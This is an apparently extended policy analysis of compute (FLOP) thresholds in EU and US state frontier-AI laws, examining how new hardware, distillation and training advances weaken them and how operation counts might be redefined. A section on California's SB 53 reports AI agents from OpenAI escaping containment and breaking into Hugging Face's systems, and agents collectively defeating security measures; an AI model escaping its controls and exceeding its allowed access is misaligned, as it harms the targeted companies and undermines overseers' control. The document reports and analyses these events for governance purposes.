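# Hardware-neutral alternatives to FLOP thresholds for triggering frontier AI obligations

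## What do FLOP thresholds do, and which parts of them depend on hardware?

A FLOP threshold is a legal cutoff that identifies the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models by the amount of arithmetic used to train them. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of text or other data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it that shape its output. The total arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute. Once training compute passes a figure set in law, the developer has duties that developers of smaller models don't, such as testing for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents.

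The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have FLOP thresholds. Legislators wrote them with data centres in mind, full of digital chips that multiply and add numbers at a known speed. If a model were trained on another kind of machine, its FLOP total might mean something different, or it might not have one.

Training compute is a total number of operations, which is easy to confuse with a chip's speed in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance is then the car's speed, and the laws set their thresholds on distance. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 AI chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. Running at full speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations.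 At that rate, a single A100 would need roughly 10,000 years to reach 10^26, the figure in the American state laws, so developers use tens of thousands of chips at once.

### The lines in force

President Biden set the first compute threshold in October 2023, in an executive order that required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. By then the EU had set a lower threshold in Article 51(2) of its AI Act. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties apply from 2 August 2025, according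 to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research service.

The American threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". (Integers are whole numbers, which some chips handle faster than fractions.) The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definition. New York's governor signed the current version on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, and the Illinois act was signed on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York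 and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, though large developers in Illinois have until 2028 to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the shared template as a national standard in practice, since developers of the biggest models will operate in all three states. In each state, the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

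The US states and the EU also differ over what computing counts towards the total. The states count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes the developer makes. The recitals of the EU Act also include the computing used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the big first run, because the research linking compute to performance covered only that stage and fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total. That advice is now outdated. A year later, Erben and colleagues warned that the link between pre-training compute and ability had weakened, because developers were getting more of their gains from later stages, from artificial data and from letting models compute for longer when they answer.

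### Why lawmakers count operations

The case for FLOP thresholds is that training compute, though not dangerous in itself, is a convenient measure that correlates with something that might be. Heim and Koessler make this case in the most detail, listing six useful features of training compute.

Compute's most important feature as a trigger is that it tracks risk, but this is also its least reliable feature. Researchers have found scaling laws, which show that a model's loss (its average error when it predicts data) falls fairly regularly as training compute increases. Models with lower loss tend to do better at real tasks, and more capable models can do more harm, through misuse or because people rely on them more. Each of these relationships is only approximate. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, and the harm a model does depends heavily on who wants to misuse it and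 how well society can cope. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

The other five features are practical. Compute is easy to measure, since it is a single number that the developer can calculate at little cost. The developer can also estimate it before training starts, because companies plan multimillion-dollar training runs carefully, so a law can require precautions, such as protection against theft, while the model is still being developed. Compute limits are hard to evade, because with a given training method, using less compute produces a worse model. (A developer who wanted to stay under a limit on test scores could perhaps manipulate the scores and keep the model.) Outsiders can check compute, since a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, without seeing the model or the data. Finally, compute tracks cost. Heim and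 Koessler estimate that the computing for a final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, at 2024 prices and excluding salaries. University groups and small start-ups do not spend that much, so the threshold does not affect them.

Heim and Koessler want the compute count used as a first filter, since it isn't good enough to decide what a developer must do about a risky model. The count picks out the few models that deserve a closer look, and tests of what those models can do then determine which safeguards they need. On this view, cruder measures should directly trigger lighter duties. Other fields also use crude numbers as filters. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, places its risk-assessment duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Erben and colleagues recommend using the compute threshold to find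 the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time.

Some critics think a count of operations cannot do even this, and Heim and Koessler accept part of the criticism. They write that compute will become less useful if scaling laws stop holding, for instance because something replaces deep learning (the many-layered neural networks behind current models). They expect any such change to be gradual. That expectation matters a good deal, because a legislature can keep up with gradual change by adjusting the threshold occasionally.

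### Two ways to count

A developer can calculate the FLOP total from the model or from the hardware, which Erben and colleagues call the parameter-based and hardware-based approaches.

From the model, the usual rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The six comes from how a standard neural network learns. To process one token, the network multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through its layers to find out how each parameter contributed to the error, and this takes about twice as much arithmetic, so another four. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

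6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is well above the EU's threshold and well below California's. The same model would have crossed the EU threshold after about 4 trillion tokens and would cross California's after about 42 trillion. Many current models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and for those the formula counts only the parameters in use, which are fewer than the announced total.

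From the machines, the formula is:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak achieved

The last term is needed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. If chips run at 40 per cent of their peak, an A100 performs about 7.5 × 10^19 operations a week, and training the model above would take 20,000 of them about 24 weeks. If the total a developer declares on the basis of the model is very different from the total calculated from chips and hours, at least one of the figures is wrong. Erben and colleagues list this kind of cross-check among the ways to verify a declaration.

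The second formula depends on hardware because it uses a chip's peak speed, which differs by number format (the A100's 312 trillion operations per second is for 16-bit numbers). The first formula doesn't include a chip, but its factor of six is based on a machine that does a multiplication and an addition for every parameter in use and every token, then runs a backward pass. On a machine where most of the network sits idle most of the time, or where the physics of the circuit does the adding, the formula still gives a number, but not the number of operations the machine performed.

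### Three ways for new hardware to break the rule

People who worry about how new hardware affects FLOP thresholds tend to conflate three problems: the unit of measurement, the price of compute, and the capability that a given amount of compute yields. These problems need different fixes, and two of the fixes contradict each other.

Some machines may perform no operations that anyone can count. An analog chip multiplies by applying a voltage across a resistance and adds by merging currents in a wire. Optical machines do something similar with beams of light, and spiking machines pass brief pulses around. A developer who trained a model on such a machine could truthfully report that it took few or no floating-point operations. The EU threshold mentions only floating-point operations, so read literally, it misses even a training run in whole-number arithmetic on an ordinary digital chip. Heim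 and Koessler noticed this and advised the EU to write "operations" instead. The American wording does cover whole-number operations, and it might even cover a digital spiking chip, which adds small whole numbers whenever a pulse arrives, but it is hard to see how it could cover an analog chip.

Who a FLOP threshold covers depends on the price of computation, even when operations can be counted exactly. If a new chip cut the cost of training a hundredfold, 10^26 operations would cost about $700,000 on Heim and Koessler's figures, and a threshold meant for a handful of giant companies would also cover university departments. The giant companies would spend as much as before and move on to 10^28 operations. Ordinary progress in chips has the same effect, but slowly. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years, so a hundredfold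 change takes about 14 years. That is slow enough for a legislature to respond, but a new type of machine might bring the same change in a single product generation.

The yield is the capability gained per operation. New hardware could raise it by making practical a training method that current chips handle badly, such as one using networks in which only a few neurons are active at any moment. If 10^24 operations on such hardware produced a model as capable as 10^26 operations do today, the model would fall below every threshold now in force. Better algorithms can also bring a capable model below the thresholds on ordinary chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that algorithmic progress in language models is equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months, or increasing it tenfold in about two and a half years. Gains from new hardware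 would add to this. They would also weaken the argument that compute thresholds are hard to evade, since that argument holds only for a fixed training method and a company could avoid the obligations by changing hardware.

If FLOP stops working as a unit, the legislature can try to redefine what is counted. If operations become cheaper, it should raise the threshold to keep exempting small developers. If operations become more productive, it should lower the threshold to keep covering dangerous models. A machine that made operations both cheaper and more productive would call for both changes at once, and no single number could then exempt small developers and cover dangerous models, as 10^26 does now. Heim and Koessler see the same tension in ordinary progress, and find it far from obvious which way a threshold should move over time.

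### Neuromorphic chips as a test case

A neuromorphic chip computes with spikes, brief signals that artificial neurons send to one another, somewhat as nerve cells do. Each neuron adds up the signals it receives and sends its own spike once the total passes a certain level. Until then it uses very little energy. Both the rate and the timing of the spikes carry information. The chip keeps its memory beside the circuits that compute, whereas an ordinary processor constantly moves numbers between the two. On some of these chips, the connections between neurons also change during use, so the system keeps learning.

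Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* that current AI regulation does not fit chips that compute in sparse spikes. FLOP thresholds assume that more arithmetic means more capability and more risk, an assumption that fails for these chips. They call the thresholds "inapplicable" to such chips and expect policies built on FLOP counts to overlook powerful systems. They see a similar problem with expecting developers to be able to hand over a model's parameters for inspection and document its training data, because a chip that rewires itself in response to its inputs has no settled parameters and no closed set of data.

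The argument about the unit seems right, if limited, but the evidence for it is weaker. Kashif and colleagues rely mainly on measurements of NorthPole, a brain-inspired chip from IBM. Sixteen NorthPole cards ran a language model with 3 billion parameters and produced 28,356 tokens a second on 672 watts. They produced about 73 times as many tokens per unit of energy as Nvidia's H100 chip, and each token arrived about 2.5 times sooner.

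The NorthPole result has several problems as an argument against FLOP thresholds. The cards were running a finished model, whereas the thresholds count the operations used in training. The model was also less than a hundredth the size of the 400-billion-parameter example above. NorthPole computed with 4-bit whole numbers, but these operations can be counted, and the American wording would cover them if they were used for training. The comparison also favours NorthPole, because the H100 handled one request at a time while the NorthPole system handled 28, and chips like the H100 normally do much more per watt when they process many requests together. Kashif and colleagues estimate that NorthPole needed about a hundredth of the H100's operations, but they infer this roughly from the activity of its connections and concede that nobody reported the figure directly. At one point they also define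 FLOPs as operations per second, although the laws they criticise set limits on total operations. The result shows that unusual chips can run models using much less energy, but it provides little evidence about whether they can train a frontier model without the law covering it.

Their point about continuous learning deserves more attention, because a threshold based on total training compute assumes that training ends. SB 53 also counts compute used for later changes that "the developer applies" to a model, but it is doubtful that this covers a chip that keeps adjusting its own connections inside a customer's car.

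Kashif and colleagues suggest two measures to replace the FLOP count and the inspection of parameters. The first is the energy a chip uses to produce a single output on a standard task. Intel's Loihi 2 chip needs about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, while graphics chips of similar accuracy need 10 to 30 millijoules. The second is the share of a system's connections that changed during a given period, which would reveal a model that is still learning or that somebody has tampered with. This could help an inspector, but neither measure would work as a trigger for frontier obligations, because low energy use shows only that a chip is efficient and neither measure shows how capable a model is.

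There is also little reason to expect neuromorphic chips to train frontier models soon. Kashif and colleagues do not predict it. They describe small production runs, high design costs and trouble with scaling up, and they mostly have in mind uses such as health monitors and vehicles. But a rule that sets its threshold in units of one machine's arithmetic has a weakness, and legislators can look for it before anyone builds a machine that exposes it.

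### Bright-line rules and open standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, because the legislature has decided in advance what counts as too fast, and a camera can enforce it. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, and someone has to judge afterwards whether the driver met it, given conditions such as fog and traffic. Rules are easy to apply and drivers know what is required, but some harmless driving breaks them and some dangerous driving does not. Standards fit the purpose more closely but lead to more uncertainty and argument.

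Article 51 of the EU Act combines a standard with a rule. Under the standard, a model has high-impact capabilities if they "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler read as a moving target that follows the frontier. Under the rule, a model is presumed to meet the standard if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The standard doesn't mention hardware, so a model from a neuromorphic or optical computer would meet it as soon as it could do what the best models do. However, its developer could not look up the answer in advance, and might disagree with the Commission about which abilities to compare and how. The presumption settles most cases quickly, but a provider can still appeal to the standard to contest it, and the Commission can use the standard to designate a model below the threshold.

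The American state laws rely on the compute threshold alone. In California, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting no later than 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. New York and Illinois call for recommended changes in yearly reports, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively. In all three states the authority can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass a new law to make them. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, through a delegated act. If new hardware arrived suddenly, this difference in procedure could matter more than the difference between a threshold of 10^25 and one of 10^26.

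### Seven yardsticks for a trigger

Any legal test for who has frontier obligations must meet several requirements, whether it is based on operations, dollars or exam results. SB 53 already requires the Department of Technology to consider some of them when recommending a new definition: how early a developer can tell whether the law applies, how complicated it is to find out, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer. Heim and Koessler add resistance to evasion and a link to risk. Because new kinds of machines may appear, the test must also be hardware-neutral, meaning that it gives the same answer for two equally capable models, whatever machines trained them.

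| Yardstick | What it requires | The operation count on today's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Knowable before training | The developer can tell at the planning stage on which side of the line the model will fall | Good: planned size and data give a close estimate |
| Checkable by outsiders | Someone without the company's secrets can confirm the answer | Fairly good for declared runs, harder for hidden ones |
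| Clear to the developer | The wording leaves little room for dispute | Fairly good, though there is no standard way to measure and the laws differ on which stages count |
| Cheap to apply | Neither side needs months of expert work | Very good |
| Hard to game | A developer cannot escape without giving up capability | Good for a fixed training method |
| Closely tied to risk | Models above the line are more dangerous than models below it | Loose |
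| Hardware-neutral | The machine makes no difference to the answer | Poor |

The first and third yardsticks are distinct because a trigger can meet one and fail the other. For example, "scores above 80 per cent on a named exam" is clear, but no developer can be sure before training what the score will be. The table omits Heim and Koessler's sixth feature, cost-tracking, because sparing small companies is a separate aim that a legislature can pursue directly, as the three states do with their revenue test.

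The criteria for choosing a measure also conflict. Heim and Koessler find that the measures closest to risk, such as capability tests, are the hardest to carry out and come too late to serve as a first filter. Hardware-neutrality creates a similar conflict. Examining the finished model is the surest way to make a measure independent of hardware, but by then it is too late to require precautions during training. A measure available earlier has to rely on inputs, such as operations, money or data, and on a guess about what model they will produce. New hardware would make that guess less reliable. A regulator who watches only for large totals might not notice the problem, because a developer whose machine performs no countable operations has no total to report.

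## Have FLOP thresholds already missed powerful models on ordinary hardware?

No developer has announced a frontier model trained on a neuromorphic or optical machine, so there is no direct evidence of how well a FLOP threshold would work for such a model. Better training methods provide indirect evidence because, like better machines, they can bring a capable model below the threshold. These methods improved quickly in 2025 and 2026 while the thresholds did not change, so those two years are a fair test of FLOP thresholds.

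### What Anthropic disclosed

An early sign came in March 2025. According to a note that Willison (2025) reposted, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that its new model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $20 million to $50 million buys roughly 3 to 7 × 10^25 operations. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger.

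On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published the record of its models' pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that this measure leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", took no more than 10^26 operations, so they still had not crossed the threshold. Many took considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a follow-up from McCandlish that the figure includes post-training, meaning reinforcement learning and the other stages after pretraining. Otherwise, the low totals might only mean that Anthropic had left out the stages where much of the work now happens.

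McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and no accounting method, and "most" allows for exceptions among the strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and probably Claude Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov puts several earlier Opus models below that figure. If that is right, the American threshold still covers the best models but misses the ones just behind them, which is a much smaller failure than missing the frontier altogether.

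Nesov's own estimates show how little outsiders knew. Before the disclosure, Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations in an 8-bit number format, on some 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The new guess is about a quarter as many operations, in a 16-bit format, on 25,000 chips. Half of the correction comes from the number of chips and half from the format, because an H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. On these figures, 25,000 chips running for the same period would perform about 7.5 × 10^25 operations in the 16-bit format, which is below California's threshold, or 1.5 × 10^26 in the 8-bit format, which is above it, though the machines and the electricity bill would be about the same. The 8-bit run might well produce the better model because it does more arithmetic, but its lower precision offsets some of that gain, and the law counts both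 kinds of operation equally. All of this is one forum commenter's reconstruction, but it shows why a total given without an accounting method is hard to check.

SB 53 still applies to a company like Anthropic when one of its models falls below the threshold. If the company has trained any other model with more than 10^26 operations, it is a frontier developer and, at its size, must have a safety framework. Other duties apply only to frontier models. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a developer must make disclosures when it releases a new frontier model, regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally, and report critical safety incidents that involve them. An Opus model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would not trigger these duties, though Anthropic could do the same things voluntarily.

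The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations probably did cover Anthropic's leading models. A model can use "considerably less" than 10^26 operations and still exceed 10^25, and nothing in the disclosure suggests that these models fell below the EU's threshold.

### Why each operation now yields more

In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, produced an essay with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. The essay describes three problems that were making the FLOP count a worse guide to capability.

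Most importantly, some operations add far more capability than others. Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning on practice problems to teach a model to think for longer before it answers. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which it believes OpenAI built by giving GPT-4o this extra training. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, rose from 48 to 77 per cent, and the score on the hardest level of the MATH mathematics test rose from 50 to 95 per cent. The added training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and Epoch AI thinks that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have changed the scores very little. A regulator using a FLOP threshold would see almost no difference between the two models. If GPT-4o had taken 8 × 10^25 operations, o1-high would probably have taken less than 8.8 × 10^25.

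OpenAI has not confirmed that o1-high came from GPT-4o, and the compute figures are Epoch AI's best guesses. Some of the improvement also comes from letting the model compute for longer on each question, rather than from training. R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a clearer example because the scores come from a single model before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 10 to 71 per cent, using about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training.

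Epoch AI's later measurements fit this explanation. On its capabilities index, which combines many tests, the best score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect somewhat, since the leading companies were by then putting their best work into reasoning models. The timing is also slightly off, because Epoch AI dates the near-doubling in the speed of progress to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, and says only that this "roughly coincides" with their rise.

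This first problem could partly resolve itself. When the 2025 essay appeared, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that starts at a tenth of pre-training compute catches up within half a year. Any further growth then raises the total, which under the American laws includes reinforcement learning. But McCandlish's figure also includes reinforcement learning, and most of the 2026 Claude models were still at or below 10^26.

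The second problem Epoch AI identifies is that the rules leave out some of the compute that improves a model. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the detailed outputs of a large "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability and needed only 3 per cent of the compute. Regulators typically count the student's training and ignore the teacher's. If the same ratio held for frontier models, and it may well not, a teacher trained with 3 × 10^26 operations could pass on nearly all of its ability to a student trained with 9 × 10^24, below even the EU threshold. Companies distil models because smaller ones are cheaper and faster to run, so a developer who does this isn't necessarily hiding anything.

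Artificial training data raises a similar difficulty. Generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model, although phi-4 is an extreme case. The EU counts such compute. But developers can also use models to filter data, write practice tasks or build simulated environments for training, and it isn't obvious which of these a rule about "generating data" includes. Developers also spend compute on reward models, which are separate models that grade answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's researchers partly credited theirs for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

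The third problem is that a model can become more capable without further training. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a Claude model a much better programmer by connecting it to tools and databases. A threshold that counts only training operations cannot capture that improvement, however carefully a legislature words it.

Epoch AI still considers compute useful for identifying which models deserve a closer look, because it expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that use the most compute. The Anthropic disclosure is some evidence against that view. If models that advanced the frontier used less than 10^26 operations, then the most capable models and the models that used the most compute overlap less than lawmakers assumed. In September 2025, a California State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as aimed at "the most powerful and expensive models", implying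 that the most powerful models are always the most expensive.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The first well-known test of SB 53's incident reporting came in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI escaped their containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). At first, this looks like another failure of the FLOP threshold.

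That threshold is separate from the compute threshold. A developer must report an event only if it involves a frontier model and is a "critical safety incident", which the law defines narrowly. Two of the four categories require death or bodily injury. Another requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The last covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to bring out such behaviour. A break-in that injures nobody and does limited damage would fall outside the first three categories whatever the model's size, and could easily fall outside the fourth.

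So the definition of harm probably excluded the incident by itself. The compute threshold might have excluded it too, but that depends on how many operations OpenAI used to train the model, which SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish. The case is therefore weak evidence against FLOP thresholds. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that California should have kept to an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. But SB 1047 also started at 10^26 operations, so it would have missed efficient models too.

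California's response went beyond incident reporting. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, cites AI agents that worked "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat companies' security measures. Experts then advised on a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state released on 18 November. The accompanying press release, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists the report's main recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and widen incident reporting. It could also order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency.

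Standards for "all AI companies" would be hardware-neutral because they need no trigger. Incident reporting would be too if the state stopped tying it to frontier models, since a break-in matters whatever hardware the model was trained on. Even with both changes, someone would still have to decide which models are powerful, because the same press release mentions independent oversight for "powerful AI models" and a start-up with a small model can hardly have the same testing duties as OpenAI. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the question of which companies the rules should cover among the choices California still has to make.

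### Would a lower line be enough?

A legislature can respond by lowering the threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic itself has reportedly proposed applying the obligations to large developers' models from 10^25 operations. That would match the American threshold to the EU's and cover any Claude model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Limiting the change to large developers also answers the main objection, that a lower threshold would burden much smaller companies.

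How long the remedy lasts depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they keep halving the compute needed for a given capability every nine months, a tenfold cut in the threshold lasts about two and a half years. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023, when President Biden's order set that figure, would need about 6 × 10^24 now, which is below the EU threshold. A legislature might accept leaving that model uncovered, since few people would still call it a frontier model, but the compute needed to match today's frontier models would fall at the same rate.

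Progress can also come in jumps. Nesov guesses that a set of improvements that became available in 2026 makes compute about three times as effective. If Anthropic's top model, Claude Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, which is also a guess, the company could now train an equally capable model with about 10^26, the American threshold. A threshold of 10^25 would still cover that model by a wide margin, and a legislature that reviews the number every year or two could probably keep up.

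Regularly lowering the threshold works well only if efficiency rises at about the same rate for everyone, so that models stay in the same order. Epoch AI makes a similar point in a note, arguing that periodic updates could handle better pre-training algorithms if those were the only change, but are probably not enough now that developers combine several methods whose effects nobody understands well. One company might distil a strong model with 10^25 operations while another spends 5 × 10^25 on a mediocre one, and any threshold low enough to include the first model would also include the second.

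New hardware would make this unevenness worse, because only developers who had the new machine would gain. If the machine's operations were a hundred times as productive, the legislature would have to lower the threshold to 10^24 to cover the best models trained on it, and would then also cover ordinary training runs that cost about $700,000. An exemption for small developers would spare most of those runs, but it would also spare a small company that owned the new machine. The California Legislature acknowledged a version of this risk in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

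A lower threshold is also harder to enforce. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 5,000 A100 chips reach 10^25 operations in about 27 weeks, while reaching 10^26 in the same time takes 50,000. Far more organisations can assemble the smaller cluster, and a regulator would have to know about all of them. backslashN sees the same problem with international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, because dangerous training could take place on unmonitored clusters if frontier models need less compute than people thought.

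Lowering the FLOP threshold would not cover a machine that performs no countable operations, because its total of zero would be below any threshold. The legislature would have to change the metric.

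## Can the operation count be rewritten to cover any hardware?

The smallest change would keep a count of operations and redefine what goes into it. A legislature could broaden the wording, weight each operation by its precision, calculate the count from the model's design, or convert machine time into hours on a standard chip. All of these can work for ordinary digital chips, but they work much less well for machines that compute through physical processes instead of digital arithmetic, or that learn continuously.

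### Broader wording

The EU's wording is the narrowest because *Article 3* of the AI Act defines a floating-point operation as one "involving floating-point numbers". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision. That covers 8-bit and 16-bit floating-point operations but leaves out operations on whole numbers.

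The advice to write "operations" instead goes back to the first version of Heim and Koessler's paper, which Heim wrote alone in April 2024. Heim wanted the threshold to stay neutral about the type of arithmetic, and thought this wording would match the American executive order. But the order's phrase, "integer or floating-point operations", is narrower because it refers to two ways of storing numbers on digital machines. "Operations" alone could also cover analog and optical computers.

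It is unclear what counts as one operation on an analog chip. These chips often arrange their resistances in a grid. A grid with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns does a million multiplications and adds up the results in a single step. That step could count as one operation, or as about two million if each multiplication and addition is counted separately.

Spikes raise the same difficulty, since a spike that reaches 1,000 neurons could count as one operation or as 1,000 additions. Any conversion rate between spikes and FLOP therefore has to be set by convention.

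Governments have set such rates before. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security changed how the United States rated computers for export control in 2006. Its *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* gave a weight of 0.9 to vector processors, which work on whole rows of numbers at once, and 0.3 to other processors. The bureau called the lower figure a "rough approximation" of how the two types compared over a range of uses. The previous formula had lasted more than a decade, but computer design had changed and the formula no longer ranked machines sensibly. An official exchange rate is therefore feasible, as long as lawmakers expect to replace it.

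Redefining an operation can fix only the unit of measurement. Article 51(3) of the EU Act lets the Commission amend the threshold in response to "increased hardware efficiency". Heim considers this reference to efficiency misplaced, because efficient chips make operations cheaper without changing how many a model needs. But however the law defines an operation, small developers would still cross the threshold as operations became cheaper, and powerful models would still stay below it as each operation became more productive.

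### Weighting by precision

American export rules for AI chips give more weight to operations on longer numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) simplified the test for which chips need a licence, which now relies mainly on a score called Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

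The 2 in the TPP formula counts the multiplication and the addition in each step. Counting both, Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The main control threshold is 4,800. With 8-bit numbers, the chip performs twice as many operations, but each counts half as much, so its TPP stays the same. Under the Export Administration Regulations, applicants add up the TPP of every chip in an order.

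TPP measures a chip's speed, but a law could weight a training total in the same way, by multiplying each operation by its bit length. In Nesov's reconstruction of Anthropic's training runs, a run on the same chips for the same time fell below California's threshold in 16-bit numbers and above it in 8-bit numbers. Weighting by bit length would remove that difference, because both runs come to 1.2 × 10^27. Both would fall below a threshold of 1.6 × 10^27, which is equivalent to 10^26 operations at 16 bits.

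A total weighted by bit width reflects the chips' work more closely than an unweighted count, but it is probably a worse guide to the model's capability. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations, yet weighting would double its total. They recommend counting all precisions equally, as the Commission does. Weighting would also make the total for 4-bit training 75 per cent lower than for the same number of 16-bit operations, perhaps without a matching loss of capability.

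Precision weights also go out of date. In 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security began counting only operations on 64-bit numbers, because counting operations on shorter numbers overstated how useful ordinary processors were for scientific computing by as much as a factor of two. In 2023, AI developers were training on shorter numbers, and the bureau was using a score that included them.

A more basic problem for unconventional machines is that an analog voltage has no bit length. Engineers could estimate one from the noise the circuit adds, but someone would then have to set another conversion rate.

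### Counting from the model's structure

A count based on the model's design could be independent of the hardware. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) wrote such a rule for exports of the parameters of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. The rule counted the operations required for every step of training "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". Its worked example, a single layer of neurons, gives the usual six operations per parameter for each piece of training data.

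This count is easy to audit for standard networks. An inspector needs the number of active parameters and the amount of training data, and the simple formula is accurate enough. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 operations from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6 per cent. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent. But developers often treat a model's design and the size of its training data as trade secrets. This is partly why Erben and colleagues prefer a count based on chips and hours, which a cloud company can help to confirm.

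The bureau's rule also dealt with part of the distillation problem. If more than 10 per cent of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate the data. If that model's parameters were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it too. A small student model could therefore cross the threshold because its teacher's operations counted towards its total. The Commission's guidelines, by contrast, leave out the teacher's training.

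Structural counts run into trouble with networks that are mostly inactive. Suppose a spiking network has 10^12 connections, of which 2 per cent are active at each step, and it trains on 20 trillion tokens at one step per token. Counting every connection in the structure gives the nominal total:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

Counting only the active connections gives the executed total, which is 50 times smaller:

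6 × (2 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^24

The model's nominal total is above California's threshold, but its executed total is below even the EU's, so whether the model crosses either threshold depends on which total the law uses.

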